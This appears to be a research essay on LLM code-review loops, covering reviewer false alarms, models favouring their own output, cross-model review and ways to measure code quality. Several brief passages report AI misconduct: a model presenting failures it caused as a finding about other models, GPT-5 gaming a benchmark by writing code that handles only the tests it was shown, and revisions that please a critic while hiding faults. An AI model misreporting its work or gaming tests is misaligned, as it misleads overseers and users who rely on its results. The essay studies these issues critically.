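Reviewers at companies that use coding agents now ask for more changes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms, using records of about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted agents early with those that adopted later or not at all. Agents raised lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

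Chen and Stratton attribute this gap to a bottleneck in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, though pull requests stayed about the same size, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper.

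If pull requests didn't get bigger, more code in each one can't explain the extra requests. Poorer drafts are a plausible explanation. Zhong and colleagues also found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. However, Pipeline Mag points out that some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages. Firms that adopt coding agents may also adopt AI reviewers, which could add comments even if the drafts are no worse. So twice as many requests doesn't necessarily mean that the drafts had twice as many faults, let alone that review removed twice as many.

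### A critic that must answer

If a critic's instructions require a comment every time, as in Self-Refine's readability prompt, it keeps commenting when no real faults remain. Some of the tools that Sun and colleagues studied come close to commenting every time. The most widely used one posts a comment for each changed file it reviews, and it posted 19,549 comments on 2,238 pull requests, or almost nine per pull request. Eleven of the 16 tools also review the entire change again on every run, so code that passed one review can get new comments in the next.

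Suppose a critic makes five comments in each review. The program starts with eight real faults, all of which the critic can recognise, and each review finds half of those left. The other comments are about style. The developer accepts every comment about a real fault and 60% of those about style.

| Round | Real faults found | Comments about style | Comments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 92% |
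| 2 | 2 | 3 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 62% |
| 6 | 0.125 | 4.875 | 61% |

By round six, the yield has fallen by 97%, but the developer still accepts most of the comments, so someone tracking only the acceptance rate would think the reviews were still going fairly well. The developer also still makes about three edits per round. If one in twenty introduces a fault, round six adds an average of 0.15 new faults and removes only 0.125 original ones.

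People may respond to similar incentives. In Mäntylä and Lassenius's study, students' grades depended partly on how many defects they reported, and maintainability issues made up a larger share of their findings than in the company's reviews. The grades may not be the reason, since the students' programs were also much smaller, although the course staff did try to discourage long lists of minor issues.

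Long runs can have other causes, such as the old bugs that may have prolonged the fifty-round pull request Wang describes.

Anthropic's Code Review can report that it found no issues, which removes the most obvious pressure to invent some. The documentation also suggests telling the tool to stop raising new minor points after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". This should save developers time, but later reviews will then contain fewer comments even if the code hasn't improved, which makes the number of comments less informative.

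## Why does a model misjudge its own code?

A model can misjudge its own code by missing a fault or by raising a false alarm, and the two errors have mostly different causes. False alarms depend a lot on the wording of the request. Missed faults are more likely when the model misreads the task the same way in review as it did when writing the code, or when it rates the code more leniently because the code is its own. A revision can also remove what the model criticised and still leave a fault in the code.

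A critic can always miss fewer bugs by raising more false alarms, or the reverse. It would miss nothing if it rejected every program and raise no false alarms if it approved every one, so a low rate of either error means little unless the other rate is known too. For example, when Wang-Lin and colleagues steered Qwen away from its internal "buggy" direction, the model stopped breaking correct programs but also stopped repairing incorrect ones.

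### Asking for faults

An instruction to find the bugs in a program implies that there are some. Suppose a critic notices an odd-looking line of a kind that occurs in 60% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones. Such a line is three times as common in faulty programs, so by Bayes' rule

odds of a fault after seeing the line = odds before × 3.

If one program in ten is faulty, the odds of a fault triple from 1:9 to 1:3, a 25% chance. If the request leads the critic to expect that half of the programs are faulty, the odds triple from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance. The critic has seen the same line in both cases but should approve the program in the first and reject it in the second.

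*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested how much the prompt affects a model's judgement of code. Five models received a written requirement and a Python function and had to say whether the function met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected on HumanEval.

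| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

In all 15 comparisons across the three sets of problems, the longest prompt led to more rejections of correct code than the shortest. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. GPT-4o gave its verdict before the explanation and the fix, so writing them can't have caused the rejections. Being asked for them seems to have made it stricter. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs it approved fell from 19 to almost none.

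The strongest reason to doubt Jin and Chen's result is that Farrag later found real defects in many of the programs labelled "correct". With corrected labels and newer models, asking for a fix raised the false-alarm rate much less. None of Jin and Chen's prompts told the model that the code had a bug, so they test the effect of presupposing one only indirectly. A prompt like Self-Refine's, which requires a suggestion every time, gives the critic far less freedom to say the code is fine.

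In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the model made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. The models rarely objected to style. Some of their objections were probably right, given the labelling errors. But mistaken objections to logic or requirements are more dangerous in a loop than complaints about names, because the reviser will change what the program does.

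### The same misreading twice

Suppose the task is to return the three largest values in a list. For the list 9, 9, 4, 2, the answer is 9, 9, 4 if repeats count and 9, 4, 2 if they don't. If repeats should count but both the writer and the critic think they don't, the critic will judge the wrong code correct. If each misreads one task in ten, both will misread only one in a hundred when their mistakes are independent, but when they always misread the same tasks in the same way, the critic won't catch any of the misreadings.

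Models do repeat their misreadings. paddo replayed real changes from a production codebase and graded the results with the tests from the original fixes. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same user-facing instruction in all four runs, at medium to maximum reasoning effort, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. These models failed when writing the code, though, and paddo didn't ask them to review the results.

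A model can also carry a wrong assumption from its work into its assessment of that work. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment carried out by GPT-6 Astra. The model set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, although its own set-up had caused them.

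However, models also miss errors that they understand. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error when someone else appears to have made it, but leave the same error alone in their own output. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Since that word gives the model no new knowledge about the error, misunderstanding can't explain most of these failures.

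Misunderstanding could still be a cause in code review. Much of the evidence for the blind spot comes from mathematics problems in which the model continues its own answer, whereas the critic in a loop usually receives the code as a document to assess. "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong, so it might well make a model doubt correct answers too, which a measure based only on errors can't detect.

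### Favouring its own output

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) reported that models tend to prefer their own summaries. Each model scored summaries from one to five, and the researchers compared the score it gave its own summary with the score it gave another model's summary of the same article. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summary 3 and Claude 2's summary 2, the Claude summary got a relative score of 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries.

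A relative score of 0.4 is perfectly fair if Claude's summary really was worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. For code, tests can provide the reference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) defines a bias coefficient for n programs,

bc = (1/n) × Σ(J<sub>i</sub> − O<sub>i</sub>),

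where J<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the judge accepts program i and O<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the program passes its tests. If a model accepts 80 of its own 100 programs and only 70 pass, its coefficient is +0.10. A coefficient of zero doesn't make the judge accurate, because ten missed faults and ten false alarms cancel out.

The best evidence that includes code comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which tested ten frontier models on tasks such as judging the correctness of code and approving pull requests. It compared the ratings a model gave the same output with and without the implication that the model had just written it. Models often rated the output more favourably when it seemed to be their own, so differences in quality can't explain the effect. The bias was strongest when the model really had just produced the output. It was much weaker or absent when the work came from a person or another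 model, even if it was presented as the model's own.

In this account, the favouritism depends on the conversation, so a loop that sends the code to a new call, with no sign of who wrote it, should avoid much of the bias. The favouritism also may not be universal. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised text against instructions that software could check.

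A model can even be harsher on its own work than another model is. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. It rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers (35%), while gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, rejected only one of them. Gemini also caught more of the wrong answers, 85% against 56%. Its review raised the number of correct answers from 52 to 58, a gain that could be due to chance, while gpt-oss-20b's review raised it to 64.

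Gemini's false alarms did little damage because it gave the same correct answer again in 15 of the 18 cases and changed to a wrong one in only three. So a model that reviews code poorly can still have a low damage rate if it rarely changes its answer in response. The comparison with gpt-oss-20b isn't quite fair, though, because 16% of that model's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which lowered both its false alarms and the number of real errors it caught.

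A model could also favour its own work without recognising it, because it judges the work by the same preferences that shaped it. In the tests that Hong and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a clean one. A model that rates cluttered charts highly will rate its own above the designer's, even without knowing who made either. If such a model repeatedly revised a person's code, it would keep moving the code towards its own style, much as if it knowingly favoured its own work. The person's version may well have been better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six current models met the standard expected of employees on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

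### Revisions that please the critic

A revision can satisfy the critic without making the code better. Suppose a shop's program reads prices from files:

```python
def load_price(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return float(f.read())
```

The critic objects that the function crashes if the file is missing, and the reviser adds error handling:

```python
def load_price(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
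            return float(f.read())
    except (OSError, ValueError):
        return 0.0
```

The function no longer crashes, so the objection no longer applies. But the product is now free whenever the file is missing, and the shop may not notice until customers do. A critic that looks for error handling will find it and may well approve the code.

This can happen without the model learning anything permanently. The loop revises the code until the critic reports no more problems, so it tends to end with a version that passes the critic's review, whether or not the code is good. Pan and colleagues showed this with essays in 2024. When a model repeatedly revised its text using a model's feedback and scores, the scores rose without a matching rise in human ratings.

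Essays can't be checked by running tests as code can, so this result probably applies more to the readability of code than to its correctness. In the study by Javaji and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's code fits the pattern, since its readability score rose while the code grew elevenfold. But the judge's scores didn't guide those revisions, and the code may in fact have become more readable.

### Claude and Codex review each other

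If the writer and the critic make the same mistakes, using a different model as the critic should help. In July 2026, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The six conditions were each model writing without review, each reviewing its own drafts, and each reviewing the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It reviewed each draft once and returned a complete program, which could be the unchanged draft. Hidden tests graded the final program.

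| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Incorrect drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |

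Claude's review raised the score of Codex's drafts by 18.1 percentage points, while Codex's review lowered the score of Claude's drafts by 8.6. Part of the difference arises because only ten of Claude's programs needed repair. A reviewer that fixed and broke programs at the same rates as Claude did on Codex's drafts would have raised Claude's score only from 91.4% to 92.7%. But Codex also reviewed Claude's code less well than its own. At the rates from its self-review, it would have lowered Claude's score to about 90.3%, rather than the actual 82.8%.

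Each model broke the other's correct drafts about twice as often as its own. The counts are too small to be sure of this difference, but it could arise if critics mistake unfamiliar approaches for faults. In one case, Codex replaced the sorted list in Claude's working solution with a heap, a different data structure, and the revised code failed the hidden tests. Helpful reviews more often kept the writer's structure and repaired one point, though this impression comes from selected cases.

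A few details weaken the case for cross-model review. At least one of the 26 repairs only removed formatting marks around a program so that the grading software could read it. Codex also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, so most of the benefit didn't require another model. No combination beat Claude writing alone, which cost about half as much as having Claude review Codex.

### A log without a control

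paddo reports a much more favourable experience with a second model. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, Codex, Grok or Gemini carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. In one case, the program counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out. In another, a user could read someone else's files by putting encoded slashes in a file path.

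The log has no control because paddo didn't also have Claude do a second review of the same changes. Any second review may find faults that the first one missed by chance, so we can't tell how many of the 29 reviews succeeded because the model was different. A fair test would have sent the same version of each change to a fresh Claude session and to another model, then compared the confirmed bugs.

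The 51 reviews also aren't independent, since the 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some commits were added between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Claude used only medium effort, which may have made its first review easier to improve on. Claude also decided which findings were real, and may have rejected correct ones if it shared the writer's misunderstanding.

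### A fresh session or a stronger critic

Starting a new session is the easiest way to change the critic, but in Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) it clearly helped only when the alternative was a second review in the original session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and compared reviews by F1, a score that combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. Review in a new session scored 28.6%, which was significantly higher than a second review in the original session (21.7%) but not significantly different from a single review there (27.1%).

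In the follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a stronger model from another developer (GPT-5.4) did no better overall than the original model in a fresh session. The fresh session did better on code, and the other models did better on documents. One fresh-session review plus one by GPT-5.4 caught more errors than two fresh-session reviews by the original model, but not significantly more than two by GPT-5.4. The gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models.

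We can't learn much about shared misreadings from these experiments, because Song planted the errors. The original model hadn't made them by misunderstanding the problem, so it may have caught them more easily than its own mistakes. The reviews of Codex's drafts are a better comparison, because those drafts contained natural errors. When reviewing them, Claude, the stronger model on these problems, produced six more correct programs than Codex did. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the older finding that repair works best when the reviewer is stronger than the writer.

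Starting a new session and using a stronger critic address different causes of misjudgment. A new session removes the earlier conversation, which is most of the reason a model judges its own work leniently, but it won't stop the model from repeating a misreading of the task description. A stronger critic should misread fewer tasks, but it will still report problems that don't exist if the prompt pushes it to, and it may help less when the drafts are already good.

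### What repetition does to each kind of error

Even different models share many errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models shared more errors. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging the severity ratings of several models consistently beat running one model several times. But Anthropic's models gave very similar ratings, so another model from the same family may add little.

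Suppose a critic misses 40% of faults and raises a false alarm on 20% of correct programs. If its errors are independent, each review has these same chances of error, whatever earlier reviews found. If they are shared, every review misses the same faults and objects to the same correct programs. The table compares three successive rounds with a majority vote of three reviews of the same version. It assumes that needless edits don't break anything or change the critic's verdict.

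| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fault missed in all three rounds | 6.4% | 40% |
| Correct program criticised in at least one round | 48.8% | 20% |
| Fault missed by the majority vote | 35.2% | 40% |
| Correct program criticised by the majority vote | 10.4% | 20% |

Independent errors average out when the loop pools several reviews before editing. When it edits after each review instead, missed faults become rarer but false alarms accumulate, because the reviser acts on each one before another review can contradict it. Errors that all the reviews share stay the same either way, however many rounds the loop runs.

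*When Does a Second Model Help?* summarises an earlier study by Song, in which a second round of review raised the number of false alarms by 62% without finding more of the planted errors. We would expect roughly this result if the two rounds raised false alarms independently but missed the same faults. Song's explanation is that the model became more confident in its earlier mistakes, in which case the false alarms weren't independent either.

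## How can quality be measured without asking the critic?

To find out whether a loop of critique and revision improves code, we need measurements that don't come from the critic and that the reviser couldn't optimise for. No single measure covers correctness, security and maintainability, so a good trial combines several. It also compares the loop with a baseline that gets the same number of model calls. Five rounds take eleven calls, including the first draft, and many methods look good with eleven calls if the alternative has only one.

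### When the same tool advises and grades

Peitek and colleagues describe an earlier system, CodeQUEST, in which GPT-4o scores a program on qualities such as readability and security, revises it using its own feedback, and repeats the process. This improved 41 of 42 Python and JavaScript examples, mostly in the early rounds. But when a model's scores guide the revision, higher scores may show only that the revision followed that model's advice.

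Liu and colleagues, who built CodeQUEST, also compared its results with those of three ordinary tools: Pylint (errors and style), Radon (complexity) and Bandit (insecure patterns). CodeQUEST's results matched the tools' results better than a baseline's did. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the code really improved. Suppose GPT-4o ranks programs in roughly the same order as Pylint but adds a point to every program it has revised. Their scores would still correlate well, and every revision would look like an improvement. A stricter check would test whether the Pylint and GPT-4o scores rise in the same programs from round to round.

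Ordinary tools have the same problem once their findings go into the prompt. Suppose a program has ten faults, and a scanner can detect four of them. The model repairs all four and adds one that the scanner can't detect. The scanner's count has fallen by 100%, but the number of faults has fallen by only 30%, from ten to seven. Because the loop removed exactly the faults that the scanner can detect, we can no longer use the count to estimate how many others remain.

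*Beyond Passing Tests*, the systematic review from October 2026, measured this effect in its own experiments. One loop passed findings from Pylint, Bandit and a third analyser back to the model. In the alternative, best-of-four, the model wrote four independent programs and the same analysers helped choose one. The table shows maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines and the scores from 1 to 5 that Claude Opus 5.5 gave the code.

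| Model | Warnings, best-of-four | Warnings, analyser loop | Judge's score, best-of-four | Judge's score, analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 10.2 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7 | 10.8 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop roughly halved the warnings, but its code did not consistently improve on independent measures. The code scored lower for every model, and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated it significantly lower for three of the four. People who rated a sample found no clear difference. Compared with best-of-four, the loop's code was significantly less complex for gpt-oss-120b but significantly more complex for Claude Opus 5.5.

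Different measures of security also gave different results. The review ran 29 techniques for writing secure code on Gemma 4 31B and compared them with choosing among several drafts. By the raw scores, 23 techniques reduced warnings from a rule-based detector, but only six increased the share of programs that both worked and passed security tests.

If a test's failures are put in the prompt, that test can't be used to grade the result either, because the model can write code that handles only the cases it was shown. The review cites a benchmark designed to catch this, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. The simplest remedy is to show the model half of the tests and keep the other half for grading.

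### Hidden tests and planted faults

Hidden tests are the best general measure of correctness, as long as they cover enough cases. We run them on every saved version of the program, preferably after the loop has ended so that the results can't influence the revisions. We should record each test separately, because a single pass/fail result for the whole program would hide a change from one failed test to ten.

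Tests can be too weak to catch damage from a revision loop, or so strict that they count a harmless renaming as damage. According to the review, a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests lowered models' scores by up to 19–29% and changed their ranking. OpenAI audited some SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

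The choice of problems also matters. One round of Self-Refine lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the extended HumanEval from 96.4% to 89.5%. On problems from programming contests held after the model's training, the score went from 69.8% to 67.9%, well within the margin of error. The model may have memorised HumanEval solutions that the revision then spoiled, or its HumanEval score may have been too high to rise much. On larger tasks in real repositories, the score fell from 75.2% to 68.5%, just outside the margin of error. Researchers using only one of these test sets could have concluded that the loop did considerable harm or hardly any, depending on which one they chose.

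Mutation testing shows how much a test suite would notice. Software plants small faults in a program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. For example, this function charges 5 for delivery unless the order reaches 50:

```python
def delivery(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose there are two tests, one for an order of 80 and one for an order of 20.

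| Planted fault | Tests at 80 and 20 | With a third test at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | Noticed | Noticed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Noticed | Noticed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Noticed | Noticed |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Noticed |
| `50` becomes `51` | Missed | Noticed |
| `50` becomes `49` | Missed | Missed |

The first two tests run every line but catch only three of the six faults. Adding a third test at 50 catches five, and a fourth at 49 would catch the last. Running this process before the trial shows where the hidden tests need strengthening. It is worth repeating on the final versions, because a loop may have added branches that the original tests never reach.

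A high mutation score still covers only the kinds of fault that the mutation tool plants. Small changes to operators and numbers won't reveal a missing requirement. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them, and the best score a suite can reach may be below 100%. For example, `total > 49` is equivalent to `total >= 50` if order totals are always whole numbers.

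### Old and new versions on the same inputs

We can also compare the original with the revised version without knowing the right answers. Software generates many inputs, runs both versions on each, and reports any differences. The two versions of `sum`, which adds up the numbers from 1 to n, give different results for every input below −1. Random whole numbers between −100 and 100 would therefore quickly expose the faulty formula, but inputs between 0 and 1,000 would never expose it.

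If the versions behave differently on a share q of the generator's inputs, the chance that N independent inputs all miss the difference is (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. With N = 1,000 and q = 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. So after 1,000 inputs without a difference, we can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on less than 0.3% of the generator's inputs. This doesn't cover inputs that the generator rarely or never produces, such as an empty file or a malicious file name.

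The method measures whether behaviour changed, not whether it was right. Nearly any difference is a fault when the loop is meant to improve readability, but when it is meant to fix bugs, some differences are intended, and someone has to check them against the specification. The method also misses any mistake that both versions share.

### Warnings, complexity and speed

Static analysers take little effort to run and give consistent results, so they are useful for tracking one specific property over many rounds, such as the number of duplicated lines or of functions with too many branches. They are much less useful for measuring how well people understand code. A 2021 study by Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 metrics with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. None of the metrics captured how understandable the code was, and combining them helped only a little.

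The evidence is slightly more favourable for cognitive complexity, a metric that gives extra weight to nested code. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an analysis of about 24,000 human ratings in which cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand code and how understandable they found it. Results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. In a separate study of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, complexity metrics added little information once the researchers accounted for size.

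Linters, which check code against style rules, measure quality imperfectly. Dantas and Maia, in *Code readability assessment and improvement*, summarise earlier findings that developers ignore many linter warnings and that linters fail to detect some of the readability improvements developers make. A revision may therefore lower the warning count through changes nobody needed, or improve the code without affecting the count.

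Even a correct count can mislead if the program grows. Suppose a loop turns 100 lines with 10 warnings into 200 lines with 12. The number of warnings per 1,000 lines falls from 100 to 60, although the program has two more warnings. We should report both the total and the number per 1,000 lines, and keep the same version and settings of each tool throughout. Tools aren't interchangeable, since Bandit flagged 28–46% of the generated programs as insecure and CodeQL flagged 9–17% of the same programs.

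Formulas that combine several metrics are even easier to satisfy by accident. The Maintainability Index combines length, complexity and a count of operators and operands. The review mentions a case where effectively empty output got a perfect score.

A program's running time depends partly on what else the computer is doing. In one experiment that the review cites, running time varied by 12% between runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. All 22 efficiency techniques in the review's own comparison beat a single draft on running time, but only nine improved the score based on instruction counts. The two scores came from different problems, which may explain part of the gap. Still, confirming a small gain in running time requires repeated runs or an instruction count.

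### Blind comparison by people

Readability depends on readers, so a trial has to include people who read the code. The simplest method is to show a programmer the original and final versions side by side, in random order and without revision numbers, and ask which one they would rather maintain.

Giving programmers a task provides stronger evidence of code quality than asking for an opinion. We could ask them what a function returns for a certain input, or where to change the tax rate, and record how long they take and whether they answer correctly. Each programmer should see only one version of each program, because understanding the first version makes the second easier to understand.

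Human raters don't agree perfectly about code quality. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, two raters scored the same 383 outputs without being told which method produced them. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three more engineers scored 114 of those outputs, and their agreement with the first two was 0.57. One of the original raters was the review's author and the others were colleagues, so they may have recognised some methods by their style.

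Because of the noise, it takes many comparisons to detect a small preference. If programmers prefer the revised version 60% of the time, we need about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A trial can reduce the total number of human comparisons by having people judge only the first and last versions and a few rounds in between.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

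A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change considers correctness, design and the project's conventions together. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 changes by AI agents and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes.

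METR used that figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model's adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates were about 24 percentage points lower than pass rates on the benchmark's tests. Some of the changes that passed had poor style, broke code elsewhere or didn't really solve the problem.

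The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best.

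The agents had one attempt and received no feedback from reviewers, so the study doesn't show how a loop would affect merge rates. But its method would suit a trial in which maintainers reviewed the first draft of some changes and the fifth revision of others, without knowing which was which.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already found that agents' working code for 18 real tasks from two large projects often wasn't usable as it stood. The problems included too few tests, poor formatting and poor general code quality. METR judged by hand whether a project could merge each change without substantial extra work. The same question is useful for a loop of criticism and revision, because "request changes" can mean anything from a missing comma to a complete redesign.

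Reviewing every version by hand would be slow. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, turns maintainers' judgements into reusable criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

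Several of these criteria would work well for revision loops. One limits which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add, so a loop that keeps rewriting unrelated code would fail. Another runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail. This is like mutation testing with the original bug as the only mutant, and it catches tests that would pass no matter what the code did.

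Ordinary tests can't detect some flaws. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to send every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of more than one line, it used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream. The output was correct, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the first line of these warnings will go to a different place from the rest.

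Compared with the previous version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, 43% more blocking criteria and more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. At its October release, the best model in its comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, against 54.6% on the previous version. The score includes partial credit for changes that pass, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

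FrontierCode also relies partly on model opinion. A language model grades code quality against the maintainers' written criteria, and in some tasks a model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose. A loop that used these criteria as feedback would need a different grader for the final code. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them, which also makes the grading harder for outsiders to check.

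### The effort of the next change

The most direct test of maintainability is to have someone change the code. In 2025, Borg and colleagues did this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended that code without an assistant. They were slightly faster with code written with AI, but the difference wasn't significant. The experiment tested AI assistants rather than repeated critique, so it doesn't show how critique loops affect maintainability, but the same two-stage design would work for testing them.

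To test a revision loop, we would write the next requirement before the first round and keep it out of the prompts. A fresh developer or agent would then implement it, starting from either the original or the round-five version. We would record whether the old and new features work, how long the change took and how many places needed editing. For agents, token count is a convenient measure of effort. In Trivedi's experiment, cleaner code reduced token use without affecting the pass rate, so the pass rate alone may be too crude a measure.

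Testing whether code stays correct after a requirement changes can contradict the metrics. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment called MaintainCoder in which code from multi-agent systems had a high Maintainability Index but became less correct after such a change. Another benchmark, SWE-CI, infers maintainability from correctness over a project's history of changes.

If the trial uses only one follow-up change, that change can favour one design by luck. The shared tax function, for example, saves work when the rate changes but gets in the way if refunds must keep the old rate. Using several requirements of different kinds makes the trial fairer. An agent based on the same model as the loop might also work more easily with that model's style than a person would, so the trial should include another model or some human developers.

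### Reverts and incidents

The final measure is what happens when people use the software. Wang describes how the Claude Code team tries to reduce the time people spend on review while tracking how often it has to revert a change and how often incidents occur. If either rate rises, the team has only moved the work from review to repair.

The share of the team's changes that were reverted fell by more than 40%, but the total number of reverts may not have fallen, because the team merged more than twice as many changes. If the share had fallen by exactly 40% and the number of changes had doubled, there would have been 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Both figures matter because the share measures how reliable the average change is, while users experience the total number of faults.

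Reverts also don't capture every fault. The Claude Code team can switch off a new feature or repair it with another change, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. A team that gets better at switching off or repairing features may have fewer reverts without writing better code. Recent changes have had less time to cause trouble, so each change needs the same follow-up period, such as 30 days.

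A team could isolate the effect of a loop by randomly assigning each incoming change to one round of review or five. If the team reverts 2% of changes after one round and 1% after five, it would need about 2,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reverts are therefore more useful for monitoring a busy project than for comparing loops in a small experiment.

### Designing a fair trial

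Suppose we want to know whether five rounds of critique make a model's programs better. We start with 200 programs, 120 correct and 80 incorrect according to strong hidden tests. The correct programs act as a control because they need no repairs, so we can count how many the loop breaks. An experiment with only incorrect programs can't measure this damage.

We save every version and critique, including rounds in which nothing changes. The loop should run for all five rounds even if the critic approves the program earlier. From a full run, we can work out what would have happened if the loop had stopped at the first approval, whereas stopping there would leave us with no data on later rounds. Running the hidden tests several times on the unmodified programs shows whether any tests fail at random.

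The most important comparison is between revised code and fresh attempts that use the same number of tokens. If a draft takes 1,000 tokens and a critique takes 300, a first draft and five rounds of critique and revision take 1,000 + 5 × 1,300 = 7,500 output tokens, enough for seven independent drafts. A full calculation should also include the tokens the model reads, which increase quickly if the prompt keeps earlier versions.

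The baseline then has to choose one of the seven drafts, using only information the loop also had, such as visible tests. Choosing with the hidden tests would give it an unfair advantage. If people wrote the starting programs and the goal is refactoring, the equivalent baseline is seven independent rewrites of the original.

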